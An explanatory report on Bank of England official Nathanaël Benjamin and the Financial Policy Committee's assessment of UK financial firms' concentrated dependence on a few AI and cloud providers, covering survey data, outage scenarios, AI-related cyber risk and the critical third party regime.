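# Nathanaël Benjamin on financial firms' dependence on a few AI and cloud providers

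## Who is Nathanaël Benjamin, and what does it mean to depend on a few AI and cloud providers?

Nathanaël Benjamin is the Bank of England's Executive Director for Financial Stability Strategy and Risk. He also sits on its Financial Policy Committee (FPC), which identifies, monitors and acts on risks to the UK financial system as a whole. He has publicly named concentration risk as one of these risks. It arises when many firms, or many functions within them, depend on the same few suppliers. Financial firms rent computing power, storage and software over the internet from cloud providers, and many now also buy AI from outside developers. If one of these suppliers fails, services could stop on the same day at many banks and insurers, including some that have no contract with it.

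### Career and present post

Benjamin's background is in financial risk. He wrote an Oxford doctorate on extreme events in financial time series, and in October 2004 he joined the Financial Services Authority, then the UK's main financial regulator. There, according to the Bank of England's *Curriculum Vitae* for him, he reviewed how banks measured counterparty risk (the risk that the other party to a trade cannot pay). During the 2008 crisis his work included controlling a distressed institution on site. In November 2008 he began a two-year secondment to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York.

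Much of his work there and afterwards concerned stress tests, in which supervisors estimate what a severe shock would do to banks' finances. In 2009 he worked on the first test to cover the large US banks at the same time, and he later co-led the design of the Bank of England's first annual tests of the major UK banks. Testing banks together lets supervisors see losses that would hit all of them at once, which they cannot see by reviewing one bank. The concern about shared technology suppliers is based on much the same reasoning.

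From 2015 to 2020 he built and ran the division that checks the financial risks the Bank itself takes when it lends or buys assets. After a year as interim chief financial officer, he led a directorate of about 300 people at the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank that supervises banks and insurers. That job covered foreign banks in the UK, and he played a leading role in the supervisory response to the banking stresses of March 2023. His CV has less on technology, although he led the PRA's data strategy and his directorate's responsibilities included regulatory technology.

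The Bank's governing body, its Court, appointed him to his present post in November 2023, as the Bank of England (2023) announced. He took over from Sarah Breeden, who had become a Deputy Governor. His first term on the FPC ended on 3 December 2026, and the Bank announced a second term the next day, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Reappoints Nathanaël Benjamin to FPC Through Dec. 3, 2029* (2026). His duties include preparing the analysis behind the Committee's judgements, so he helps shape what the other members read and also takes part in their decisions.

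### What the Financial Policy Committee can do

Before the 2008 crisis, UK supervisors concentrated on the soundness of individual firms. The crisis exposed a gap in the oversight of the whole system, and the Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee* page presents the FPC as the response. An early version of the Committee began work in 2011, and it took its permanent form in 2013. It focuses on systemic risk, which is the risk that a disruption spreads widely enough to stop the financial system providing services the economy needs. Benjamin calls what households and businesses need from finance "vital services", which include payments, lending and insurance.

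The Committee normally has thirteen members. Six are Bank staff, including the Governor and Benjamin, and five come from outside. The other two are the chief executive of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates conduct and markets, and a Treasury official who has no vote. The Committee usually meets four times a year.

The FPC has two formal powers, directions and recommendations. A direction is a binding instruction to the PRA or the FCA, for example on how much capital banks must hold to absorb losses. A recommendation is not binding, but the Committee can issue one to either regulator on a "comply or explain" basis, which means a regulator that doesn't follow it must publicly explain why. The Committee has used recommendations to limit the share of risky mortgages that banks take on.

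The FPC can also make recommendations to "virtually any UK authority", as Benjamin (2025) told investment managers in his speech *Picking what matters*. For example, it can advise the Treasury on which financial activities should be regulated.

The FPC can direct only the two regulators, and a direction cannot give a regulator a power it lacks. The FPC therefore cannot order a cloud provider to fix a weakness, and it cannot make the PRA issue such an order unless the law already gives the PRA authority over that provider. The critical third party regime can provide that authority by letting the Treasury bring important suppliers under the regulators' oversight.

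The PRA's work is microprudential, meaning it concerns the soundness of individual firms, while the FPC's is macroprudential and concerns the stability of the whole system. A PRA supervisor might ask whether a particular bank could keep its payments running if its software supplier went out of business. The FPC would want to know how many other banks use that supplier, and whether people could still pay for things if all those banks lost it at once.

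Benjamin kept to this division of labour in July 2026. When an MP asked how far he could see inside the "black boxes" of the technology companies due to come under the new regime, he replied that PRA colleagues would supervise those companies (Treasury Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026).

Benjamin himself has said little about supplier dependence, mainly in written answers to MPs in December 2023, hearings in January 2024 and July 2026, and the June 2025 speech. The Committee's publications, such as the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), cover AI and operational risk in more detail, but they list him as one of several members and give the Committee's collective view.

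### The layers of AI supply

A financial firm that "uses AI" is usually buying several things at once, often without a separate bill for each.

The best known is the foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model, on which developers build many products. Training one takes so much computing power and money that most companies pay to use someone else's. Usually, the customer's software sends a request over the internet and receives the model's answer, while the model stays on machines that its developer or a cloud provider controls. Some developers publish their models for anyone to download. A bank that runs such a model on its own computers doesn't need the developer's service to be working, but it still inherits any faults in the model.

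The model relies on cloud computing. Large models run on specialised chips in data centres, and few banks own enough of these chips to serve millions of customers. The same cloud provider may also store the bank's records and run its website.

Data enters in two ways. The developer trains the model on a vast collection of text that the bank will probably never see. Each time someone uses the finished product, it may also draw on the bank's own records and on information the bank buys, such as credit files, market prices or identity checks.

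The last layer is the software that lets employees and customers use the other layers. It includes the user interface, the standing instructions to the model, the connections to the bank's systems and the filters that catch unsuitable answers. One company may operate at several layers. Google, for instance, develops foundation models, rents out cloud computing and sells office software with AI built in.

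An invented example shows how the layers fit together. A bank buys a customer-service assistant for its mobile app from a software company, and that is the only contract it signs. When a customer types that her card is missing, the app sends her message to the software company's program. The program looks up the bank's rules on lost cards, adds them and some instructions to the message, and sends all of it to a foundation model.

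The software company pays an outside developer for each request to the model, which the developer runs in a cloud provider's data centres. The program checks the model's reply and, once the customer confirms, sends a request to the bank's own systems to freeze the card. A data company may also be involved, perhaps to confirm that the phone belongs to the customer.

If the cloud provider's data centres go down, the assistant stops, even though the software company and the model developer have done their jobs. The bank has no contract with the cloud provider, so it may have no right to be told when service will return and no say in which customers the provider reconnects first. Any claim for compensation would have to go through the software company. Risk managers call such a supplier a fourth party because it supplies the bank's third-party supplier.

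If the call-centre software runs in the same data centres, the telephone line that the bank may be counting on as a fallback will also fail, just as customers who cannot use the assistant start to ring. Switching to another software company might not help, since its assistant might use the same model and the same cloud. The chain can also cause trouble without an outage. The developer might replace its model with a new version, and the assistant would begin to answer differently although the bank had changed nothing.

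To find these dependencies, the bank has to ask its supplier about that supplier's own suppliers, and the answers go out of date whenever one of them signs a new contract. Benjamin has described a financial version of this problem. In the Bank of England's *Questionnaire for Nathanaël Benjamin on their appointment to the FPC*, he wrote that banks find it difficult to add up their direct and indirect exposures to private equity, and that firms have often struggled to avoid large concentrations. He was not writing about technology there, but a bank that looks only at the suppliers it pays directly will underestimate its reliance on a cloud provider, much as one that counts only its direct loans will underestimate its exposure to a private equity group.

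### Three kinds of dependence

Discussions of AI suppliers often run together three problems that call for different remedies.

Outsourcing risk is a risk to one firm. If the software company in the example goes bankrupt and no other bank uses it, only that bank's customers lose their assistant. The bank can reduce this risk on its own by negotiating better terms, keeping staff who can take over, or planning how to move to another supplier. A microprudential supervisor can check whether it has done so.

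Concentration risk arises when many firms share a supplier, and examining each firm separately can miss it. If ten banks use ten different suppliers, and each supplier fails independently on one day in a thousand, the chance that all ten banks lose service on any given day is (1/1,000)<sup>10</sup>, or 10<sup>−30</sup>, which is effectively zero. If all ten banks instead use one supplier with the same record, each bank still loses service on one day in a thousand, so a supervisor examining any one of them would see no change. But the chance that all ten lose service together rises to one in a thousand, or about one day every three years.

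Real failures are not fully independent and often last hours instead of days, but the calculation also helps to explain why firms keep choosing the same suppliers. A large cloud provider may well be more reliable than the alternatives. If the shared supplier in the example failed on only one day in five thousand, every bank would be better off, and the total days lost across the ten would fall by four-fifths. But about once in fourteen years, all ten would stop at once.

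Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much worse it is for ten banks to have outages on the same day than on ten separate days. For payments it is probably much worse, because a customer whose card fails can often use a card from another bank, but not if that bank is down too. The difference hardly matters for an assistant that answers questions about branch opening hours.

Shared errors can occur even when every system is running normally. Suppose several lenders use the same foundation model to summarise companies' accounts, and the model tends to omit a certain kind of debt. The lenders will all underestimate the risk of lending to the same borrowers, and will tend to suffer losses at the same time. In trading, firms that rely on the same model might sell the same assets in response to the same news and push prices down further. This can happen even if the firms use different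 cloud providers and software companies.

Benjamin made similar distinctions at his appointment hearing, according to the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2024). He described the quality and safety of machine-made decisions within individual firms as a matter for bodies such as the PRA. The risks to the system he listed included herding, in which firms behave alike, growing concentration in the third parties that provide AI technology, and cyber risk. His point about individual firms concerned their decisions rather than their outsourcing contracts, so the match is not exact, but he did treat reliance on a common supplier and common behaviour as separate risks.

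Firms need different protections against each kind of dependence. A bank that runs one model on two clouds can keep working through an outage at either, but it will repeat the model's mistakes on both. If it instead runs two models from different developers on one cloud, it can catch some of those mistakes but has no protection when the cloud goes down.

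## What has Benjamin said about this dependence, and how does he decide which risks matter?

In his June 2025 speech, *Picking what matters*, Benjamin mentioned the subject in only part of one sentence. When listing the FPC's recent work on identifying risks, he named climate change, "increasing concentration of critical third-party suppliers, and AI".

In the 2025 speech he listed suppliers and AI separately, although he had linked them at his appointment hearing. He did not say that AI suppliers are concentrated, name a company or estimate the damage a failure could do. He was also describing the Committee's work (it had published a report on AI two months earlier), so the sentence is weak evidence of his own view.

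### What he told banks as their supervisor

His most specific comment dates from July 2022, when he was supervising international banks at the PRA. In *New tides*, a speech to the banking trade body UK Finance, he said that banks' relationships with critical suppliers were becoming as important as those with their large financial counterparties (Benjamin, 2022). He added that chief executives might need to start making different types of phone calls.

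Earlier in the same speech, Benjamin explained why counterparties worried him. Counterparty failures cost banks more than $50 billion in the 2008 crisis, and 70% of that came from similar contracts with a few specialist insurers. He also cited Archegos, an investment firm that was a client of many banks and collapsed in 2021. A bank that looked only at its own dealings with Archegos would have missed the size of the firm's total bets. Benjamin wanted banks to assess a client's positions across the whole market, and to demand any information they lacked from the client.

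He did not extend this advice to suppliers. A bank that did would ask its cloud provider how reliable its service is and how many other banks rely on the same data centres. The comparison with counterparties is limited, because a bank can cap its exposure to a counterparty and take collateral, but collateral doesn't help a customer whose payment won't go through.

Benjamin also told the banks to "complete their operational resilience homework" before they adopted AI, introduced the cloud or took on new third-party relationships in any material way. Operational resilience is the ability to keep important services running through a disruption, or to restore them in time. He thought a small fraction of the past decade's earnings should more than cover the cost.

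Six months later he and Rebecca Jackson, a PRA director, wrote to the chief executives of international banks about the year's priorities. In the letter, *Banks active in the UK* (Benjamin and Jackson, 2023), they reported a material increase in outsourcing, particularly to cloud providers. They expected each bank to keep its important services within the limits it had set for disruption, even where it relied on a supplier. For example, a bank that had decided customers could go no more than a day without making payments would need to meet that limit during a severe but plausible outage at its cloud provider. The letter covered the duties of individual banks and, for suppliers that matter to the whole sector, referred to a policy that the UK authorities were still developing.

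In his July 2023 speech *Yesterday's logic*, Benjamin (2023) again told banks to make their existing business operationally resilient before expanding. He didn't discuss AI or cloud suppliers, although he closed with a quotation he got from ChatGPT by describing the speech to it.

Speaking in Newcastle in December 2025, Benjamin also said that many cyber-attacks had targeted the suppliers of larger companies to reach those companies' systems. Some of these suppliers are fintechs, young firms that build financial technology, and he said the cost of cyber-defence could hold back the small ones. He suggested clearer guidance, more information about threats and "sandboxes" in which firms can test new digital business models. He did not link this to concentration, but if security costs burden small suppliers most, banks may end up buying more from the large ones.

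No more specific comments from Benjamin on AI or cloud suppliers have come to light beyond these remarks and his answers to MPs. The European Systemic Risk Board's *Broadening horizons* (2025), the programme for a September 2025 conference that covered AI and systemic risk, lists him on a panel about system-wide stress testing. His views on supplier dependence therefore have to be inferred largely from how he ranks risks in general.

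### Three operating modes and four questions

In June 2025, Benjamin said the FPC has three operating modes: identifying, taking action and monitoring. In the identifying mode, the Committee asks whether a change in the financial system poses a material threat to vital services. If it finds a systemic risk, it takes action, which can mean tackling the risk at its source, building resilience, trying to change firms' behaviour through public statements, or preparing tools for a crisis. It can also support another authority's action. It monitors risks that are not currently systemic, or that someone is already mitigating.

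The Committee has used more than one of these modes in its mortgage policy. In 2014 it capped loans of at least 4.5 times the borrower's income at 15% of new mortgages. It also recommended that lenders check whether borrowers could cope with a three-percentage-point rise in interest rates. It later reviewed both measures in its monitoring mode, and in 2022 it withdrew the interest-rate check because the cap had a similar effect.

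Benjamin placed supplier concentration and AI in the identifying mode. He presented them as subjects the Committee was assessing, and did not say it had judged either to be a systemic threat.

To decide what deserves the Committee's time, he uses four questions:

- Is the issue systemic, both in its structure and under plausible scenarios?
- Are other authorities largely dealing with it?
- Is mitigation already under way?
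- Have things changed materially?

He called these rules of thumb and attached no scores or thresholds to them. He did not apply them to technology suppliers, but under them a cloud outage that stopped payments at several large banks would probably count as systemic, and the loss of a tool for writing marketing emails would not.

The questions about other authorities and mitigation could then lower the priority of even a serious risk. Because the UK has a regime for overseeing critical third parties, the Committee might decide that other authorities are already handling the problem. That would fit Benjamin's reply to an MP in July 2026 that his PRA colleagues would supervise the technology companies. The danger is that a regime can exist for some time before it makes any supplier more reliable. Much would depend on how strictly the Committee reads "largely".

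The last question gives it a reason to look again. If banks that had used AI to summarise documents began using it to approve payments, a failure would do far more harm, even if their supplier stayed the same.

### Resilience in advance or intervention afterwards

Benjamin sees a key judgement in whether to build resilience before a shock or have tools ready to step in after one. Nobody can predict every crisis, and he warned that trying to prepare for all of them would produce what some have called the "stability of the graveyard", a system so heavily protected that it stifles long-term growth and so weakens its own resilience. The Committee therefore aims for resilience only against scenarios that are severe but plausible.

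A year later, Benjamin (2026) used the phrase again in *It's all about the role of money*, applying it to rules that make banks hold so much capital that they cannot meet the demand for credit. But he defended strong capital standards in the same speech, citing Bank of England analysis that puts the average cost of a financial crisis at around 43% of GDP.

When markets seize up, the Bank can intervene with money. One of Benjamin's examples is a facility that lends to non-bank firms, such as pension funds, when the market for UK government bonds stops working properly. Money is much less useful against a technology failure. The Bank could lend to a firm left short of cash because an outage delayed its incoming payments, but a loan would not restart the data centre or correct a faulty model. His framework therefore seems to call for more preparation against supplier failures than against market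 shocks, though this is an inference and he has not said so himself.

A bank that prepares by keeping a second cloud provider on standby pays for capacity it may never use and has a more complicated system to run. Benjamin wants the Committee to weigh such costs, and said it would never choose a policy that it thought would lower long-term growth. He cited bank capital and mortgage limits as cases where the Committee had measured costs and benefits, but offered no equivalent for back-up technology.

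He also wants financial firms to use more of this technology. In the June 2025 speech, he named AI and cloud computing among the innovations that good regulation can help firms adopt safely. In Newcastle that December, he said the FPC had made responsible adoption of new technology, including AI, one of its three priorities for growth. UK output per hour grew by only 0.6% a year on average between 2010 and 2019, and he saw AI as a possible way to improve on that. He said the Committee also worries about "not enough risk being taken in good times".

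This is a warmer tone than he took in 2022, when he told banks to do their homework first. He had changed jobs in between, and in November 2024 the Chancellor had asked the FPC to look for ways finance could contribute more to growth without undermining stability. The two messages are compatible, since "safe" and "responsible" adoption presumably includes the homework, but there is still a tension between them because wider adoption can add to concentration risk. Benjamin did not say in either 2025 speech how much extra dependence the gains would justify.

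### Vital services and companies outside finance

Benjamin's framework is "agnostic" about which part of the financial sector provides a vital service. This is partly a response to the growth of non-banks, such as investment funds and insurers. Benjamin (2025) pointed out in *Getting liquidity where it is needed* that they hold around half of the financial system's assets. Half of all lending to UK companies now comes from outside the banks, and a company that loses its credit is in trouble whether the lender was a bank or a fund.

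He starts with the firms that deal directly with households and businesses, then works back to whatever those firms rely on. For example, banks use the interest-rate swaps market to protect themselves when they offer fixed-rate mortgages. Few borrowers have heard of that market, but it strongly affects the rate they pay.

Benjamin described only dependencies within finance. He did not extend his reasoning to technology suppliers, but the same logic applies to them. If what matters is that people can pay their bills, then a cloud provider whose failure would stop payments deserves attention much as a bank would. Size alone would not make a technology company a concern. A large company that hosts banks' training videos might matter less than a small one that checks payments for most of the sector.

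A test in Benjamin's 2026 speech could help to draw this line. He suggested that financial stability policy should deal most directly with anything that impairs the basic functions of money, such as its use in payments, or disrupts the services that deliver those functions. A long payments outage would clearly meet this test.

Benjamin also said in that speech that policy in core financial markets should generally focus on activities more than on types of firm, which might seem to count against overseeing individual suppliers. He used this argument to oppose direct limits on hedge funds' borrowing. On this view, one fund's difficulties are a matter for its owners and investors, so long as the market as a whole keeps working.

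This makes sense for a fund that others can replace, but customers of a failed cloud provider may be unable to switch to another that day. Benjamin allows exceptions for firms whose weaknesses directly affect core funding markets, and gives money market funds as an example. A supplier that many banks rely on to make payments seems closer to that exception than to a hedge fund.

### The comparison with private equity

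Benjamin has said much more about private equity, in which funds buy companies that are not listed on a stock market. His account does not concern AI, but it illustrates how he reasons about hidden and shared exposures.

Benjamin (2024) says in *Not-so-private questions* that the industry's assets grew from about $2 trillion in 2013 to about $8 trillion in 2023. Banks lend to the companies that the funds own, to the funds themselves and to the funds' investors, so one bank can be exposed to the same company several times. Outsiders cannot easily see how much debt has built up across these layers. Fund managers also value the funds' assets themselves, typically once a quarter, which can hide a fall in value until it is large.

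He feared that a shock could cause correlated losses, with several banks losing money at once, and could cut off funding to businesses. He considered the effects on markets, vital services and systemically important institutions, and found reason for concern in all three. He also valued the industry, which had about £250 billion invested in UK companies, and wanted it to keep growing safely.

Cloud and AI supply has similar hidden layers. Losses on private equity loans can build up over months, and banks hold capital to absorb them, whereas a cloud or AI outage can begin within minutes and capital does not restore the service.

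When Benjamin gave evidence to a House of Lords committee in November 2025, Baroness Noakes asked him what problem would remain if every bank had properly added up its own exposures. He replied that the banks themselves would be resilient, but that nobody would know how the reactions of banks, funds and insurers would combine (Financial Services Regulation Committee, *Growth of private markets in the UK following reforms introduced after 2008*, 2025).

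The Bank of England's answer is an exercise in two rounds. It gives participants a scenario and asks what they would do. Then it checks their plans against each other and goes back to any firm whose plan would not work. For example, a fund might be counting on a loan from a bank that tells the Bank of England it would not lend.

The same approach could test plans for a cloud outage, although Benjamin has not proposed this. Ten banks might each have a sensible plan to move to the same second provider if their first one failed. Testing whether the plans would work together would mean asking that provider if it could take on all ten banks on the same day.

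## How concentrated is the supply, and how could a provider's failure spread?

Whether a second provider could take on all those banks depends on how many of them share the first. The Bank of England and the FCA collect figures on this in a survey of AI use, which the FPC uses to monitor AI risks. They published the fourth edition, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*, on 26 October 2026.

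### What the survey measures

The 2026 survey received responses from 196 financial companies, including banks, insurers and investment firms, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). Of these, 105 completed a longer version with questions about AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with limited supervision. The previous edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), had 118 respondents.

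| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | 75% | 86% |
| Share of all AI systems that third parties supply | 33% | 39% |
| Share of all AI systems that firms rate as high-materiality | 16% | 7% |
| Share of high-materiality systems that third parties supply | 35% | 53% |
| Top three providers' share of reported cloud relationships | 73% | 79% |

The last 2026 figure also covers other computing services. The regulators warned that differences in scope and respondents limit comparisons between the editions.

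Firms rate a system as high-materiality when they consider it important, for example because it affects many customers or informs major decisions. Few systems are rated this way, and the share has fallen by more than half. This supports the view that losing an AI supplier would mostly be an inconvenience.

Firms now report many more AI systems, including more high-materiality ones, according to *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026). Third parties also supply a larger share of the high-materiality systems than before, so the number they supply must have grown by roughly half or more. Some of that growth reflects the 78 extra respondents.

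The ratings also reflect how important a system is to a single firm. A coding assistant might be of low materiality to every bank that uses it, yet put the same mistake into all their software.

The 2024 survey asked firms to name up to three providers each for cloud computing, models and data. The three most common names in each category made up 73% of all the names given for cloud, 44% for models and 33% for data. In 2022, the shares for models and data were 18% and 25%.

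Suppose 100 firms each named three cloud providers, for a total of 300 names. If the top three providers had a 73% share, they would account for 219 of those names, so an average of 73 firms would have named each one. An outage at any of them could then affect most of the sector.

A large share of the names in the survey does not necessarily mean that a provider's failure would do much damage, because the survey did not measure how much work each provider does. A bank that runs its payments on one cloud and stores old records on another would name both, and each would count once. The top three providers' share can even rise when firms become safer, for example when banks that rely on one large cloud provider sign up with another as a standby.

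But the count can miss fourth parties, such as a large developer whose model the bank gets through a small software company.

Many firms know little about the AI they buy. In 2024, 34% said they completely understood the AI they used, and 46% said they only partly understood it, largely because of third-party models. Wraight reports that in the 2026 survey, 77% of respondents had deep knowledge of the systems they had built, but only 24% had it of those they had bought. For bought systems, 81% relied on contracts and the vendor's assurances. These may satisfy a bank that the product works, but the bank is unlikely to learn from them how many of its competitors would lose the same product at the same time.

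### From an outage to missed payments

In April 2025, the FPC used the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) to describe how a provider's failure could spread. Benjamin was already an FPC member, but the report cites none of his speeches. It does cite speeches by Sarah Breeden and by Jonathan Hall, an external member.

The Committee imagined that banks had come to rely heavily on outside vendors' models to serve customers. If one or more key models stopped working, many firms might be unable to deliver vital services, such as time-critical payments.

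For this to happen, the model would have to be essential to making the payment. If an outage stopped only a chatbot, customers could still pay through the rest of the app. The bank would also have to lack a fallback, such as staff or older software, and the outage would have to last longer than the bank's customers could wait.

Few firms seem to be in that position yet. According to DIGIT, 16% of the firms that answered the detailed questions in 2026 used AI agents for automated messages to customers. No more than 9% expected to use agents within a year for sensitive tasks such as starting payments, executing trades or approving outcomes for customers.

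AI can still affect payments indirectly. In 2024, a third of respondents used it to detect fraud, and a bank that loses its fraud checks may have to hold back payments. Building its own model would not fully protect the bank because, as the Committee noted, firms may still rely on cloud computing to run models they developed in-house.

The Committee was particularly concerned about cases in which firms could not move quickly to another provider. To switch models, a bank has to check that its instructions still produce acceptable answers, connect the new model to its systems and make sure that customers' data will be safe. It can do much of this in advance, but it cannot count on finding spare computing capacity when it needs to switch unless it has reserved some.

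The AI Consortium, through which the Bank and the FCA consult industry and academics, has also discussed this problem. Its members include people from banks, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft. They speak for themselves, and their views are not Bank policy. Breeden co-chairs the group, and Benjamin is not on the attendance lists for October 2025 or February 2026.

The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2025) list limited computing capacity among the main concerns of an October workshop on concentration risk. The consortium's February *minutes* (2026) add that a few providers also hold much of the specialist expertise that firms might need in an emergency. If a widely used service failed, its customers would compete for the same engineers and computers.

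One counterargument is that models are becoming interchangeable. Several developers offer models that can summarise a document or answer a customer's question, and the FPC said in 2025 that widely available open-source models could reduce concentration. Consortium members also discussed small language models, which can be easier to control and better for privacy but are less flexible. A bank that ran one on its own computers could keep a narrow service running during a cloud outage.

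The technology trade body techUK argued in a November 2026 paper that finance needs control and choice more than ownership, writing that "UK financial services don't need to own the tech stack to be sovereign." In the paper, techUK considers how more competition and choice in AI and cloud computing could help financial firms grow, according to Business Quarter's *Financial firms face growing AI dependencies* (2026). techUK represents technology companies, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but more competition would make switching providers easier.

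The Consortium's workshop was less optimistic about the choice available now. It reported limited alternatives for models and computing power, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for June. It had surveyed its members' professional contacts, who may not be typical of the sector.

Both sides may be right about different tasks. A bank would probably need only days to replace a model that summarises its meetings. Replacing one that works through a dozen of its internal systems would take much longer.

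### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

The FPC's 2025 report cites a failure at a shared supplier. CrowdStrike makes software that monitors its customers' computers for signs of cyber attack. On 19 July 2024 the company distributed a flawed update that crashed Windows computers around the world.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after about 80 minutes, but this did not repair the computers that had already crashed. Technicians had to fix many of them by hand, which took some organisations days. The Bank of England report names the incident as a cause of temporary outages in important banking and payment services. The London Stock Exchange's news service also could not publish company announcements for a time, although trading continued.

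The outage did not become systemic, probably because the disruption was uneven. Firms that did not use CrowdStrike's software on Windows kept working, so many customers whose bank or card was affected had another way to pay. The cause was also an accident that engineers soon identified, whereas an attacker might have kept changing methods while engineers responded.

An outage at an AI developer could be easier to repair. Banks usually reach a model over the internet, so the developer could restore service to every customer at once by putting the previous version back on its own machines. But if a model became slightly worse at assessing loans instead of crashing, banks might not notice for months.

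### Shared flaws and sudden updates

The FPC described how an undetected error in open-source components or data that many firms share could lead them to misprice loans. Several important banks could later lose money and cut their lending, or people could lose confidence in other banks.

The Committee compared this with the 2008 crisis, when many institutions had mispriced the same debts. A plan for recovering quickly would not help, because nothing would appear to have failed.

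In April 2025 this was still mostly a concern about the future. The Committee reported that banks' use of AI to manage credit risk was at an early stage overall. Insurers already widely used AI models to set prices and decide which risks to accept.

The Committee also saw reasons AI might help financial markets, even though shared models could make traders sell at the same time. Firms could use AI to manage their risks better, and investment managers could use it to offer clients more varied portfolios, which would make their trades less alike. High-frequency traders and quantitative hedge funds also tend to build their own models, so they are less likely to share a vendor's mistake, although their models could still end up similar.

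Updates can also introduce the same error at many firms. Consortium members said in February 2026 that vendors often change their models at short notice, and that firms have limited control over the changes and little information about the schedule. If a developer adjusted its model to give shorter answers, for example, assistants at every bank that uses the model might stop mentioning an overdraft fee. Each bank would need to repeat its tests, possibly within days.

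At the October meeting, members gave the example of firms that use the same AI models to help write code. The firms' programs, and the faults in them, could become very similar. In February, members said that AI systems that act quickly and with little supervision could fail in similar ways at several firms, even where the underlying models differ.

They also worried about the remedies. For example, a "kill switch" that shuts down a faulty system could also block payments across the financial system.

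Agents could add to all these problems because they typically rely on models and infrastructure from a few dominant providers. Members thought that agents' autonomy and the immature standards for connecting them could also help a flawed update spread between firms. An agent that can change records in several systems may do considerable damage before anybody notices, whereas a bad summary does harm only if someone acts on it.

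In October 2025, members agreed that there were few large-scale uses of agents. In February they said firms were still concentrating on lower-risk applications but might move to riskier ones to seek higher returns. By the 2026 survey, 80% of the firms that answered the detailed questions had deployed agents, DIGIT reports. Most used them to support human decisions, and only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. Having a person approve each action limits the damage if that person has the time and knowledge to spot a mistake.

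### Cyber risk in 2026

In its July 2026 report, the FPC judged that recent progress in AI had significantly increased the risks to financial stability from cyber and operational weaknesses. One of the questions Benjamin uses to rank risks is whether something has changed materially, and by the FPC's judgement it had.

The Bank of England report describes tests in which the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, had models attack simulated company networks. The strongest models of the time carried out long attacks with little human help. Nobody was actively defending the networks, so the tests do not show that a model could break into a well-protected bank. But the Committee warned firms not to assume such limits would last.

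AI also helps defenders, but this creates extra work. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 bugs in one month, about 20 times its normal rate. Each fix changes working software and could cause a new fault, as CrowdStrike's update did.

Suppose one update in 10,000 causes a serious outage. A supplier that issues 50 updates a year would expect one such outage every 200 years, but at 1,000 updates a year it would expect one every ten years. The increase may be smaller, because companies can put many fixes into one update, or larger, because staff who have to work faster may make more mistakes.

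The Committee described three scenarios, and shared suppliers matter in all of them. In the most favourable one, defenders stay ahead of attackers, but firms may come to depend on a few AI developers to find and fix weaknesses. The Committee called this a possible "new channel of concentration risk".

If smaller companies fall behind, an attack on one supplier could disrupt several financial firms. The supplier might also shut down a service as a precaution, which would affect its customers in much the same way. In the worst case, attackers exploit the same weaknesses at many firms, and suppliers cannot help all their clients at once. Disruption could then spread through payments, trading and the systems that complete trades.

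Financial firms also depend on AI developers for access to the newest models. When the Committee wrote its report, developers either restricted their most advanced models to trusted users or released them with safeguards against misuse. A bank that wasn't a trusted user might have to defend itself with weaker tools than its competitors, and so might a small supplier that many banks share.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would reduce this dependence. The Committee cited evidence that they were only four to eight months behind the best restricted models. However, they also make attacks a greater concern, because attackers can download them too and can often remove their safeguards easily.

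In November 2026 the Committee returned to the subject and said that developments in AI were deepening connections across the financial system through common technologies and providers. According to the Bank of England, both agents and open-weight models had become more sophisticated since July.

Firms also expect the problem to grow. Wraight reports that 40% of respondents to the 2026 survey rated dependence on critical third parties as a high or severe concern, and 63% expected it to be one within one to three years. These opinions do not measure how likely a failure is, but the companies that gave them know how much they plan to buy.

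The strongest argument for accepting some concentration is still that large providers are reliable, because they can afford more security experts and spare equipment than most banks. The Committee's July scenarios partly support this. In one of them, the largest firms and most established providers adapt well, and the trouble starts at smaller shared suppliers.

Authorities therefore have to watch more than the largest providers. UK Finance drew a similar lesson from the July report, noting that the Bank also expects important technology suppliers to be resilient even if the Treasury has not designated them as critical third parties.

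## What powers does the Bank of England have over AI and cloud providers?

The Bank of England can set rules for a technology supplier, demand information from it and order it to act, but only once the Treasury has designated that supplier as a critical third party (CTP). By early December 2026 the Treasury had designated nine companies, including some of the largest cloud providers but none whose main business is developing AI models.

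The law gives these powers to the Bank itself, the PRA (which is part of the Bank) and the FCA. Each must consult the other two before using them. The law does not give the powers to the FPC, on which Benjamin sits.

### How the Treasury designates a supplier

The FPC began monitoring firms' reliance on outside suppliers in 2017. According to HM Treasury's *Critical Third Parties Approach to Designation* (2024), the FPC concluded in 2021 that dependence on a few cloud and other providers could increase risks to financial stability unless regulators oversaw those providers more directly. Parliament created the regime for overseeing them in Section 18 of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2023*.

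The legal test has two parts. First, the company must provide services to at least one regulated financial firm, payment company or piece of market infrastructure, such as a clearing house. Second, the Treasury must believe that a failure or disruption of those services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system, or confidence in it. The Treasury can assess the services individually or together. It must consider how much essential activities depend on them, and how many firms, and of what type, use them.

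The test is based on the consequences of a failure, not its likelihood, so a cloud provider with an excellent record can still meet it.

The Treasury decides which suppliers to designate, usually on the regulators' recommendation, though it can act without one. According to the Bank of England's *The Regulators' approach to the oversight of critical third parties* (2024), the regulators look first at concentration, including how important the supplier's customers are to the financial system. They then consider what the services are used for and other factors, such as whether rival suppliers have the capacity to take on its customers. They do not usually recommend a supplier if another regulator already oversees the resilience of the same services.

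The Treasury must give the company a chance to respond, and usually allows three months for this. It expects the whole process to take about six months. Parliament does not debate or vote on the decision.

### Applying the test to a foundation model

Suppose six large banks use the same foundation model to check payments for fraud before releasing them. An AI developer built the model, and a cloud provider runs it in its data centres. The banks have contracts only with the cloud provider, which pays the developer a fee.

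The cloud provider clearly meets the first part of the test, because it serves banks. Six banks is a small number of customers, but they handle a large share of the country's payments. If they had to hold back payments whenever the model was unavailable, and could not replace it quickly, the Treasury could reasonably decide that the provider meets the second part too. The Treasury's case would be much weaker if the banks could return to their older fraud software the same afternoon.

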